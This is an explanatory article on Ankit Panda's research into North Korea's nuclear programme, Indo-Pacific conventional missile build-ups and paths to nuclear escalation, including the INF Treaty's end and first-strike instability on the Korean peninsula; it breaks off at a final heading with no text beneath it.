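# Ankit Panda's research on missile arsenals, nuclear escalation and emerging technology

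## Who is Ankit Panda, and which ideas does the work rest on?

Ankit Panda researches nuclear strategy and is the Stanton Senior Fellow in the Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. According to *Ankit Panda*, a Carnegie staff biography, Panda previously covered international security as a journalist and was an adjunct senior fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that has long worked on nuclear weapons. Panda also hosts *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a podcast on nuclear matters from the website War on the Rocks, and writes the newsletter Nukesletter.

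Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the conclusions in these works are Panda's own. The earliest of the main works, *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (2020), grew out of research Panda did before joining Carnegie. Its publisher, Hurst, introduced Panda as a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and a senior editor at *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs.

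### The main works

Panda's *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (2020) recounts the history of North Korea's nuclear program and describes what Kim wants from it, which is above all to stay in power. Panda's long Carnegie report, *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals* (2023), covers the rapid spread of mostly non-nuclear missiles in Asia and the danger that their use could set off a nuclear war. His book *The New Nuclear Age* (Polity, 2025) looks beyond Asia to all the nuclear-armed states.

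Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of Panda's work in 2026. A March report on AI and nuclear weapons (FAS, 2026) included a background paper by Panda. In April Panda and Reddie (2026) discussed experiments that place language models in simulated nuclear crises in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. A Nukesletter essay on whether AI resembles nuclear weapons led to an hour-long interview on the podcast Angry Planet, *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. In September Panda published another essay, on AI systems that nobody controls and the wars they might provoke. Panda also chairs a working group on AI and nuclear command and control at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

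*The New Nuclear Age* best shows how these interests fit together. Panda divides the time since 1945 into three ages. During the Cold War, two superpowers deterred each other. Afterward, governments concentrated on cutting arsenals and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Since about 2020, the world has been moving into a third age that is more dangerous and harder to understand, with more nuclear-armed rivals watching one another and most of the old arms control treaties gone. Kirkus Reviews' *The New Nuclear Age* highlights the fear that China's buildup could push the United States to enlarge its own arsenal and so start a three-way arms race. New technologies add to the danger to different degrees. The historian Christopher Harding, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The wages of a nuclear war*, reports that Panda does not think hypersonic missiles are transformative in themselves. A national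 missile shield worries Panda more, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may frighten its opponents into acting. Panda found few experts who wanted AI involved in the decision to launch, and saw a likelier danger in its use for tracking an enemy's hidden weapons.

That last judgment may need some revision. In August 2026, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda discussed on Panda's podcast how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible (*Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, 2026). Strategists are plainly now considering the idea, though exploring a policy's logic does not mean recommending it.

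In the most searching review so far, also titled *The New Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Mark Bell (2026) calls Panda's book the most comprehensive and accessible overview of the subject, then asks how new the new age is. Panda describes US cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear forces as "old wine in a new bottle". The old wine is the attempt to disarm an opponent, which American planners pursued throughout the Cold War. Perhaps, then, there has been a single nuclear age, dangerous from the start. This disagreement is largely about how to divide nuclear history into periods, and it doesn't refute the dangers Panda lists.

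Bell also raises a more awkward objection by asking why the governments Panda describes would take Panda's advice. Panda advises nuclear-armed states to leave each other's nuclear forces alone, keep their interests within bounds and accept that North Korea will stay nuclear, yet describes governments that compete hard for nuclear advantage and are eager to threaten each other's arsenals. Panda's answer, in the words Bell quotes, is that they should "fear the bomb". Fear did help to produce the treaties of the Cold War, but a frightened government may just as well buy the means to destroy its enemy's missiles, and a good deal of Panda's work is about governments doing that.

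### Deterrence and escalation

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or that the losses would outweigh the gains. For example, Russia has not struck the NATO territory through which arms reach Ukraine, and NATO never imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine, arguably because each feared a direct war with the other. Engelsberg Ideas, drawing on Panda's book, explains that nuclear deterrence requires the enemy to be vulnerable to one's weapons, and enough of those weapons to survive a surprise attack to strike back. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their own missile defenses to preserve this vulnerability, reasoning that two countries open to retaliation would have less cause for an arms race.

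Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made this promise to allies including South Korea, Japan and Australia. Such a promise is harder to believe than a threat made in self-defense, because the protector would be risking its own cities for someone else's. North Korean missiles that can reach the American mainland have increased doubts about the American promise in Seoul and Tokyo. A Chinese military official told an American, "You care a lot more about Los Angeles than Taipei," making the same point about Taiwan, which has no treaty guarantee.

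Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's weapons, launchers and command systems, with nuclear or conventional arms. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers proposed a surprise air attack on the Soviet missiles in Cuba using only conventional bombs. Kennedy judged it too risky. Counterforce is attractive because a missile destroyed before launch can't kill anyone. But the attack has to find nearly all of its targets, and even the ability to attempt it weakens the opponent's confidence that its weapons would survive.

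Crisis stability is the absence of strong pressure on either side to strike first or escalate in a crisis. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find contribute to it, because a government that has them can wait during a crisis without fear of losing its ability to retaliate. First-strike instability is the opposite condition, in which each side gains by striking first, so fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack. In Panda's account, the two Koreas come close to this condition because each has plans to strike first if an attack seems imminent, and each knows that the other does too. In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of mutual fear "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it can lead to war even if neither side wants one.

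Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or prevent it. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. A laminated card with a daily code and a bag of strike options are always close by, and the president might have only about fifteen minutes to respond to a Russian attack. An enemy who cuts communications between leaders and the forces that launch the weapons can disarm a country without destroying any warheads, so leaders may react to a strike on a bunker or a radio station as they would to a strike on the missiles.

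That last possibility can lead to inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side acts deliberately without expecting its opponent to find the act so threatening. The US Department of Defense gave an example in 2019, when it acknowledged that attacks on the command centers of China's conventional missiles could also damage the country's nuclear command and control, and leave Chinese leaders feeling that they must use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

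Accidental escalation is different because nobody intended the act. In March 2022 an Indian crew fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It killed nobody, relations were fairly calm, and Pakistani officials asked for an explanation instead of retaliating. Panda sensibly concludes that the same error at a tenser time might have ended differently. One case cannot show how often such accidents would end peacefully, but it does show how much people's interpretation of an accident depends on what they already expect.

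### How missiles differ

Most of Panda's cases turn on theater-range missiles, which are missiles for use within a region, with a range of up to about 5,500 kilometers. The 2023 report sorts them by distance:

- Short-range: 300 to 1,000 kilometers
- Medium-range: 1,000 to 3,000 kilometers
- Intermediate-range: 3,000 to 5,500 kilometers

A missile's range determines which targets it can threaten, and the way it flies affects how much warning the other side gets and how well that side can guess the target.

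A ballistic missile uses a rocket to throw its payload high and fast. The rocket then burns out, and the payload falls towards the target, mostly under gravity. Flight times are short. Even North Korea's older missiles would reach South Korea in minutes, and its intermediate-range Hwasong-12 could reach the US territory of Guam in about twenty minutes. But a long-range ballistic missile climbs above the atmosphere, where ground radars can detect it from far away, and a good tracking system can work out roughly where it will land. Some newer payloads can steer near the end of their fall to improve their aim or dodge defenses.

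A hypersonic glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but it drops back into the atmosphere early and glides most of the way at more than five times the speed of sound. The name is misleading, because ballistic payloads have come down at hypersonic speed for decades, and a glide vehicle often takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile of the same range. Unlike a ballistic payload, it can turn during the long middle of its flight, so a defender who has seen the launch may still not know the target. A large maneuver early on reduces its speed and range. China was the first country to field such a weapon for regional use, the DF-17.

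Cruise missiles are more like small pilotless aircraft. They fly under power within the atmosphere all the way, and most are slower than sound. An American ground-launched model from the 1980s flew at 880 kilometers an hour, so it would take nearly three hours to travel 2,500 kilometers. But cruise missiles are small, fly low and can change course, so defenders often notice them only as they approach and can have less usable warning than they would with a faster missile.

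Panda judged in 2023 that no country in the region except the United States could track missile launches reliably, and American systems make mistakes too. In early 2022, US aviation authorities briefly halted air traffic on the West Coast after a North Korean test because they were concerned that the missile might be heading there.

The type of fuel also matters. Crews generally have to fuel a liquid-fueled missile before firing it, which takes time and makes the missile easier to detect. A solid-fueled missile leaves the factory with its propellant inside, so it is quicker to launch and harder to destroy before launch. This may reassure the country that owns it while alarming others.

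A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an observer may be unable to tell which. The leading example is China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can reach Guam and whose crews can swap one kind of warhead for the other in the field. By US estimates, China had between 16 and 30 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and about 250 in 2022. The older DF-21 family also has nuclear and conventional versions, but these are easier to tell apart because the nuclear DF-21A looks different from the conventional models. Observers sometimes disagree about whether a missile is dual-capable at all. Chinese state media presented the DF-17 as a conventional weapon in 2019, but parts of the US intelligence community appear to believe that it can carry a nuclear warhead.

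### The INF Treaty and its end

For three decades, the two largest nuclear powers had almost no ground-launched missiles of this kind because they had agreed to give them up. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Despite the treaty's name, the ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft.

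The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a dispute over missiles in Europe. In the later 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads, and NATO governments worried that it would weaken the American promise to defend them. In 1979 they decided to bring in new American missiles while offering talks on limiting such weapons. Soviet leaders disliked the short flight time and accuracy of one of the new missiles, the Pershing II, so each side had weapons the other wanted removed. Negotiations took most of the 1980s. The ban became worldwide partly because Japan's prime minister, Nakasone Yasuhiro, pressed for it. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

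The United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014, over a cruise missile that officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on August 2, 2019. About two weeks later the Department of Defense fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometers, its first such test in at least thirty-two years.

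The formal reason for leaving the treaty was Russian cheating, but the United States was also concerned about China, which had never joined. Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that 95 percent of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty. Trump also mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal, and the new American missile programs have focused on Asia. It is hard to say which reason mattered more, though the programs suggest that China was not an afterthought.

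In Panda's view, China benefited from the INF Treaty, which it never signed. It could build as many ground-launched missiles as it liked, while its planners had to prepare only for American missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. After the treaty ended in 2019, they had to allow for American ground-launched missiles too. The United States was now free to build these missiles but had few places to put them. Apart from Guam, it holds little suitable territory in the western Pacific, and no Asian ally had agreed to host them when Panda's report appeared in October 2023.

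## Why might North Korea use nuclear weapons early in a war?

North Korea never joined the INF Treaty, and in the treaty's last years it tested missiles of nearly every range. Panda's explanation in *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* is that the Kim family has wanted nuclear weapons since the Korean War, needs them to keep the United States and South Korea from attacking or overthrowing it, and will not give them up. Kim Jong Un inherited the program, but when he took power at the end of 2011 the country was still "a borderline nuclear aspirant", as Panda put it in The Diplomat's interview *Ankit Panda on Kim Jong Un and the Bomb*. By 2020 Kim had overseen four nuclear tests and more than 100 missile tests.

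### The tests of 2017

Three steps in one year changed the American view of the program:

- **July 4 and 28:** North Korea flew the Hwasong-14, its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), meaning one with a range above 5,500 kilometers. Outside analysts put its range at up to about 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach the American West Coast.
- **September 3:** It carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test, of what it called a thermonuclear bomb. Goldston (2018), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the explosion at some ten times the power of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, which works out at roughly 150 to 200 kilotons. Other estimates vary widely.
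- **November 29:** It flew the larger Hwasong-15, with an estimated range of about 13,000 kilometers, enough to reach the whole United States.

North Korea fired these missiles almost straight up, so that they fell into the sea near Japan. Analysts calculated the missiles' ranges from the height and duration of the flights, assuming a light payload. The tests also did not show whether a warhead would survive the fall through the atmosphere at the end of a normal flight. In June 2026, some experts still doubted that North Korea had working nuclear missiles that could reach the American mainland, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* (2026).

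Kim declared the deterrent complete anyway. Panda thinks Kim had calculated that three ICBM flights were enough to frighten American planners, and senior US officers testified that year that they took the missiles seriously. Panda's reading seems right, because a president deciding whether to attack North Korea would want to be sure that no warhead could reach an American city, and nobody could promise that after 2017.

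### Going first

North Korea would probably lose a long conventional war. Its opponents have better aircraft and more precise missiles, and the United States could ship in a large army, as it did before invading Iraq in 2003. Kim's position would get worse each week he waited. His best hope of stopping an invasion is therefore to threaten nuclear use before the invading force is ready, and to make the threat believable, he has to prepare to carry it out. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who has written with Panda, calls this posture asymmetric escalation, in which a conventionally weaker state threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a stronger opponent from starting or continuing a conventional war.

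In his book, Panda imagines Kim deciding to use nuclear weapons, in a passage quoted in Leon Sigal's 38 North review, *Two Hands Are Better Than One*. Kim first fits warheads to his short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Their targets include the American air base on Guam, the US headquarters at Yokosuka in Japan and an American missile defense battery at Seongju in South Korea. Strikes on these would slow the American buildup and weaken missile defenses. Kim holds back his ICBMs to make an American president hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. Panda writes that to "go first and go big" would have "terrifying consequences", and that Kim would consider it only in a "total crisis".

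The plan depends on that hesitation. If the United States retaliated anyway, Kim would have destroyed the regime that the weapons were supposed to protect. So the plan makes sense only to a leader who thinks the regime or its weapons are about to be destroyed regardless. Fear of a disarming attack is therefore at least as dangerous as fear of an invasion.

### Who could give the order?

If only Kim can order a nuclear strike once a war has started, killing him or cutting his communications with the missile units might disable the whole force, which gives an enemy good reason to try. Kim could guard against this by allowing commanders to launch on their own. They could then still launch if he were killed or cut off, but an officer might misread a radar screen, lose contact with Pyongyang and assume the worst, or disobey orders.

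In *Command and Control in North Korea*, Narang and Panda (2017) expected Kim to worry more about the first danger. They suggested that North Korea had a "fail deadly" system, one that errs on the side of launching, because it feared decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off its leaders. A reply in War on the Rocks (2017) pointed out that at most thirteen countries have ever become nuclear powers. With so few cases, analysts have to argue from analogy, and their conclusions depend on which analogy they choose. Panda told The Diplomat that North Korean command and control was a blind spot for American intelligence as well.

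In September 2022, North Korea adopted a new law on its nuclear forces. *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula* (Panda 2024) explains that Kim remains the only person who can authorize nuclear use, but the law allows for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear attack if an enemy kills him or damages the command system. With this law, North Korea is warning Washington and Seoul that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear attack. To carry out such an attack, some officers would already need to have warheads, launchers and any necessary codes, and they would have to work out in the middle of a war whether Kim was dead or communications had failed. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim has given any officers that power.

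### Two plans to shoot first

Panda's 2024 article in the magazine Arms Control Today applies this reasoning to the two Koreas. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it has built a force of precise conventional missiles and a "three-axis" plan for using them. The first axis, Kill Chain, would destroy North Korean missiles before launch. The second is air and missile defense. The third, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, would kill the North's leaders in response to an attack. Seoul has spent heavily on these capabilities since Park Geun-hye's presidency (2013–2017), and the conservative government that took office in May 2022 talked openly about preemption and decapitation.

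Kim Jong Un announced in 2021 that North Korea would develop tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, and later indicated that many of the new short-range missiles would go to frontline army units. Their likely targets are ports, command posts, radars, missile defenses and the airfields that house South Korea's stealth fighters. To be of much use, these weapons would have to hit the airfields before the aircraft took off.

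Suppose an exchange of artillery fire grows into a crisis that neither government wants. North Korean crews drive their launchers out of the shelters, because launchers in known places are easy to destroy. South Korean officers can't tell whether the crews are hiding or preparing to fire, and Kill Chain works only before a launch, so they ready their own missiles. Kim sees this and has to consider that he or his frontline weapons may not survive the day. The units near the border are the most exposed and have the least time to decide. Each side's precautions give the other a reason to act sooner, a problem known as first-strike instability.

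Small clashes have also become more dangerous. In November 2022, a North Korean missile crossed the sea boundary between the two countries for the first time, and South Korea fired three across it in response. In January 2024, the North fired 200 artillery rounds near the border, and the South responded with 400. A 2018 military agreement restricted such activity near the border, but the North has abandoned the agreement and the South has resumed some of the banned activities.

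South Korean governments have serious reasons for these plans. About half of the population lives in and around Seoul, minutes from North Korean launchers, and no defense stops every missile. If Pyongyang intends to use nuclear weapons early whatever Seoul does, destroying a launcher beforehand could save a city. Threatening the leadership also follows from Panda's own account, since a ruler who built the bomb to survive should most fear a response that kills him. The alternative is to rely entirely on the American promise of extended deterrence. The policy also reflects the events of 2010, when North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing scores of people. Several officials from that time returned to office in 2022, convinced that only firm shows of force would deter the North.

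Kill Chain has the usual weakness of counterforce, which is that it might miss some of the weapons. Panda doubts that even American intelligence could locate all the North's mobile missiles, and an attack that missed ten of them would give Kim a strong reason to fire those ten. Panda therefore proposes steps that wouldn't require North Korea's agreement. Seoul would say publicly that it would not launch a massive preemptive attack on the North's nuclear forces early in a war. The United States would promise not to interfere with the nuclear command and control of any nuclear-armed opponent, for example by cyberattack. Both would keep their 2023 warning that any North Korean nuclear attack would meet a "swift, overwhelming, and decisive" response.

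These changes would require South Korea to give up little, which also limits their effect. It would still have the missiles, and Kim would probably pay more attention to those than to a speech. In *Pursuing Stable Coexistence*, Aum and Panda (2025) observe that conservative and progressive governments in Seoul have followed much the same defense strategy and bought many of the same weapons. Friendlier language alone has not achieved much so far. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has called for peaceful coexistence between the Koreas, but a year later the North Korean Foreign Ministry dismissed this as a "deceptive farce" (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*).

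### Did Kim ever mean to disarm?

Sigal, who has long studied negotiations with North Korea, thinks Panda's book is much too sure of Kim's intentions. His review lists episodes that are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Kim family was determined to have the bomb whatever the consequences. North Korea stopped extracting plutonium for weapons in 1991, before it had a bomb, and did not resume until 2003. In 1994 it agreed to shut down its working reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and to scrap two larger ones under construction. In return it would get two reactors less suited to making bombs, which it would need American cooperation to run. It disabled facilities at Yongbyon again in 2008. In 2018 Kim halted nuclear and long-range missile tests before proving that an ICBM could deliver a warhead.

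Sigal believes that North Korea wanted an end to American hostility, partly to depend less on China, and that Panda hardly considers this. In the book, Panda also wrongly writes that the North Koreans, rather than Donald Trump, walked out of the Hanoi summit of February 2019. Panda plays down the value of closing Yongbyon, although negotiators had been discussing weapons facilities there besides the reactor. He also doesn't explain how nuclear weapons would rescue the economy, on which the regime's survival also depends.

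Sigal also criticizes Panda's remedy. In the book, Panda calls for arms control that would first cap the arsenal, then reduce it and eventually eliminate it, though he sees almost no chance of elimination. Sigal thinks the plan offers Kim little beyond some sanctions relief. Pyongyang has long asked for smaller military exercises, a peace treaty and diplomatic relations.

Events since 2019 support Panda's view. Kim renounced the testing halt that December. In 2022, he resumed long-range missile tests and declared that North Korea would never give up its nuclear weapons. Constitutional amendments in May 2026 made those weapons central to the country's defense, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). But Kim's actions after the Hanoi summit failed can't show what he or his father would have accepted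 earlier.

Panda has since moved some way toward Sigal on this. In *If Trump Wants to Meet Kim Again, He's Got One Big Opportunity*, Panda (2025) writes that North Korea in the past "remained willing to contemplate denuclearization" if American policy changed. Aum and Panda point out that between 1994 and 2002, when North Korea and the United States were talking, North Korea tested only one ballistic missile and extracted no plutonium. They cite a 2017 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that North Korea behaved less provocatively in periods of engagement. This is a correlation, and governments may find it easier to talk when tensions are already low. Aum and Panda's proposals now include some of what Sigal found missing, such as declaring the Korean War over and no longer sending American bombers and nuclear submarines to the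 peninsula.

### The arsenal in 2026

On June 3, 2026, Kim visited a new uranium enrichment plant, the third that North Korea has shown publicly. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Panda's *New uranium plant brings North Korea closer to mass-producing nukes* (2026) treats the visit as evidence that Kim's plan to mass-produce warheads is credible. The plant is probably at Yongbyon, where international inspectors had been using satellites to track the construction of a similar building.

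Lewis and Lair (2025) had estimated from satellite images that this building could produce 73 to 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, on top of about 232 kilograms from the plants already known. After North Korea released its pictures, the British nonprofit Vertic estimated that the building could produce about 160 kilograms a year from more than 9,000 centrifuges, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capacity Could Increase by 75%*. That would be enough for about six more warheads a year, at roughly 25 kilograms each.

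Estimates of North Korea's whole arsenal differ, partly because they count different things. The Federation of American Scientists put it at about 60 warheads in March 2026. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Stockholm research institute SIPRI also counts around 60, plus material for at least 30 more. In August, South Korea's defense minister gave a range of 80 to 120, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Trump Puffs Up Engagement With North Korea, But Can We Trust Him?* Jeffrey Lewis has argued that the total could be in the low hundreds. If the known plants have been running near full capacity for several years, 60 looks like a conservative estimate.

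The number of warheads North Korea has affects how a war might go. In 2024, Panda thought Kim probably lacked the fissile material to arm all the new kinds of missile in quantity. With a small stock, every warhead given to a frontline unit is one fewer for the ICBMs that are supposed to deter American retaliation. A larger stock would let Kim arm both and put nuclear weapons in the hands of more officers.

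### Coexistence or denuclearization?

Panda concludes that the United States should put preventing war ahead of disarming North Korea. An August 21, 2026, article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes this argument under the title "Trump Wants Kim Back at the Table. He Must Focus on Coexistence, Not Denuclearization". In Aum and Panda's fuller version, Washington would keep up deterrence, resume regular talks and tolerate the North's arsenal for now, while denuclearization remained a distant hope. Panda thinks American officials should keep that hope private, because Kim said in September 2025 that he would meet the Americans if they dropped their "absurd pursuit" of denuclearization.

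The best argument against this is that Washington could not recover what it gave up. Kim Taesung, in NK Insider's *Trump wants Kim back at the table*, supports talks without preconditions but opposes unconditional concessions. If the United States gave up the long-term goal of denuclearization, or cut its exercises with South Korea, before North Korea had taken any step that outsiders could verify, it would help make the North a normal nuclear power. The goal has not always prevented talks. The Cipher Brief points out that Kim Jong Il accepted denuclearization in a joint statement in 2005 and that Kim Jong Un accepted it in Singapore in 2018. Other governments would also be watching, because North Korea is the only country to have left the Nonproliferation Treaty and then built the bomb. South Koreans who want their own bomb would ask why they should go without.

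Panda replies that acknowledging the arsenal gives North Korea no new legal status, just as India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons without treaty recognition. Lower tension might also weaken the demand for a South Korean bomb, since surveys found less support for one in calmer periods. Both camps would talk now and keep disarmament as a distant aim, but they disagree about whether Washington should keep stating that aim in public. Panda's compromise is to make it a private aspiration, but people already discuss it in published articles, and Kim has little reason to think the Americans have given it up.

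In August 2026, the United States and South Korea cut their summer exercise from eleven days to five as a gesture from Trump to North Korea. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that the North had "no interest" in the reduction, and a day later it fired about a dozen ballistic missiles. 38 North's *A Door Ajar, a High Bar* (2026) interprets the response as an attempt to get larger concessions. The cut was a poor test of Panda's proposal because the State Department still publicly demanded complete denuclearization, but the North's response suggests that shorter exercises won't be enough.

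In October, Panda put the chance of a Trump–Kim summit around the November Asia-Pacific meeting in China at below 10 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Trump-Kim summit unlikely in near future amid N. Korean demands* (2026). No summit took place, and in early December Kim made the first official state visit to Beijing by a North Korean leader since 1982. In *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, Feng (2026) notes that the public summaries of Kim's last three meetings with Xi Jinping all left out denuclearization, which China used to support.

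## How could conventional missiles in Asia lead to nuclear war, and what would lower the risk?

In *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals*, Panda counts seven governments that are adding large numbers of missiles: China, Taiwan, Japan, Australia, the United States, North Korea and South Korea. Most of the new missiles carry conventional warheads, and each government has good reasons for wanting them. But in a war over Taiwan or Korea, several of these governments would fire at one another's bases, radars and command posts, and one with nuclear weapons might interpret the strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Panda considers this the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin in Asia.

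### Why seven governments want more missiles

China was never a party to the INF Treaty and has far more ground-launched theater-range missiles than the United States. China's missiles are meant mainly for a war over Taiwan. Chinese military texts describe missile attacks on an enemy's early-warning and command systems, and some American analysts fear that China would open a war by striking US air bases and supply hubs. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China fired ballistic missiles over the island for the first time.

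Taiwan's leaders have long believed that missiles able to hit the mainland deter an invasion more cheaply than missile defenses do. Japan came to a similar view more slowly. After North Korea fired a rocket over the country in 1998, Japan invested heavily in missile defense, but in 2020 it canceled two planned defense sites, partly because of the cost and the risk that spent rocket stages might fall on homes. Two years later, a new national security strategy endorsed missiles that could hit launchers on enemy territory. The two parties then in government disagreed over whether enemy command posts were acceptable targets, and the strategy does not settle the question.

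Australia is arming mainly against China, and South Korea mainly against North Korea. An agreement with Washington limited South Korea's missiles from 1979 until the two governments scrapped it in May 2021. Doubts about American protection are another reason for the buildup. Nakatani Gen, a former Japanese defense minister, said in 2020 that Japan "cannot take for granted" that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Japan.

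American supporters of ground-launched missiles point out that warships can't reload their launch tubes at sea, and that ships and aircraft may be far away when fighting starts. But the military need is less obvious than they suggest. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, said the United States could meet all its military requirements while obeying the INF Treaty.

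Panda describes these programs, among others, as they stood in October 2023:

| Owner | Missile | Range in kilometers | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Precision Strike Missile | 400+, later about 1,000 | Close to fielding |
| United States | Typhon, a launcher for SM-6 and Tomahawk missiles | 240 for the SM-6, 1,600 to 2,500 for the Tomahawk | In service |
| United States | Dark Eagle, a hypersonic glide vehicle | 2,775+ | In testing |
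| Japan | Longer-range Type 12 cruise missile | 1,000+ | In development |
| Japan | 400 Tomahawks for warships | 1,600 to 2,500 | Planned purchase |
| Australia | Tomahawks for warships | 1,600 to 2,500 | Planned purchase |
| Taiwan | Hsiung Feng IIE cruise missile | 600 | In service |

Taiwan was also developing the Yun Feng, a faster cruise missile that the head of Taiwan's legislature suggested could hit Beijing. In an opinion article for Breaking Defense, Panda (2023) expected the region to hold thousands of new missiles by the 2030s.

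### How Beijing or Pyongyang could misread a limited strike

Conventional missiles are now so precise that some governments hope to destroy nuclear launchers without using nuclear weapons. Panda doubts that they could destroy enough of the launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft patrolled the areas where they expected to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles but failed to stop the launches. Sensors have improved much since then, but North Korea can hide launchers in hundreds of underground sites.

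China still has to plan for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces with conventional missiles. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that conventional hypersonic missiles that can reach "heavily-defended, high-value targets" could help deter nuclear rivals. Panda thinks Beijing and Moscow probably took this as a hint that the United States might use such missiles against their nuclear forces. He sees fear of such attacks as one reason for China's nuclear buildup. China has about 620 warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

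A government could appear to be planning to disarm its opponent even when it is not. Panda traces part of this danger to ambiguity about a missile's payload, target and platform. Payload ambiguity matters most before launch, when an attacker may destroy a nuclear missile after mistaking it for a conventional one. Target ambiguity concerns missiles already in flight, especially glide vehicles, which might be heading for a radar station or a leadership bunker.

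Platform ambiguity is uncertainty about what fired a missile, and therefore about who did. The American, Japanese and Australian navies will all have Tomahawks. China has little reason to think that Japan or Australia would try to destroy its nuclear force, but it has feared for years that the United States might. If a Japanese missile hit a Chinese command post and China thought it was American, China might retaliate against the United States.

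People can also mistake a missile accident for an attack. One night in October 2022, during a tense period with North Korea, a South Korean missile flew inland instead of out to sea and crashed on an air base's golf course, about 700 meters from homes. Some people who saw videos of the fire feared that the North had attacked. The following month, a stray Ukrainian air defense missile killed two people in Poland, and an American intelligence official told the Associated Press that the missiles were Russian. NATO worked out what had happened before anyone retaliated. Such an assessment can take hours, and North and South Korea might not wait that long because both plan to shoot first.

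### The DF-26 and Guam

China's DF-26, whose warheads can be swapped, shows how payload ambiguity could affect a real military decision. The US estimates that Panda cites rose fastest between 2019 and 2020, from 80 launchers to 200. The Pentagon's 2023 report put the number at 250 at the end of 2022. FAS suggested that this probably included launchers still at a factory in Beijing, according to EurAsian Times' *China 'Rapidly Expands' DF-26 Ballistic Missile Launch Capability*. In satellite radar images of the factory, the defense intelligence company Janes counted 59 launchers in September 2024 and 26 that December, and concluded that the missile force had probably taken delivery of the others. The number in service has therefore probably grown.

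Suppose that China fires conventional DF-26s at the air base on Guam during a war over Taiwan. American commanders want to destroy the launchers before they can fire again. Satellites might show them a brigade's base, some of its shelters and a few launchers on the road, but not which warhead each missile carries. Even a correct guess could be out of date by the time the American missiles arrived. The commanders order conventional strikes on the base, the launchers and the brigade's command post. The strikes reduce the number of missiles that hit Guam, but they also destroy several nuclear-armed launchers and cut a communications line that carried nuclear orders.

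Chinese leaders would know which of the lost launchers had nuclear warheads and, if their communications still worked, that most of their other nuclear forces had survived. They could not know whether the Americans had realized what they were hitting, whether an ally had fired some of the missiles, or whether a second wave was heading for China's long-range missiles. In the first hours, a strike to protect Guam could look much like the start of a disarming attack.

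Some facts make this scenario less alarming. A separate organization keeps China's warheads in a central underground complex and smaller regional stores, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so an early American strike might catch the DF-26 launchers without nuclear warheads. China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, although many American officials doubt it would hold in a crisis. And with about 620 warheads, China would not be close to losing its ability to retaliate if a few DF-26s were destroyed.

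Panda accepts that a larger force should make Chinese leaders more willing to wait, but he doesn't want to rely on calm judgment during a war. The damaged command post may be the more serious problem. Leaders can count what remains after losing a few launchers, but they may not know what else is gone if they have lost contact with their forces.

A newer Chinese missile, the DF-27, could put American leaders in the same position. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had fielded the missile, which has a confirmed conventional role and can reach the continental United States, according to an article carried by Business News Orange County (2025). An American president who saw one coming might have to decide how to respond before knowing whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

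### Why a new INF Treaty is unlikely

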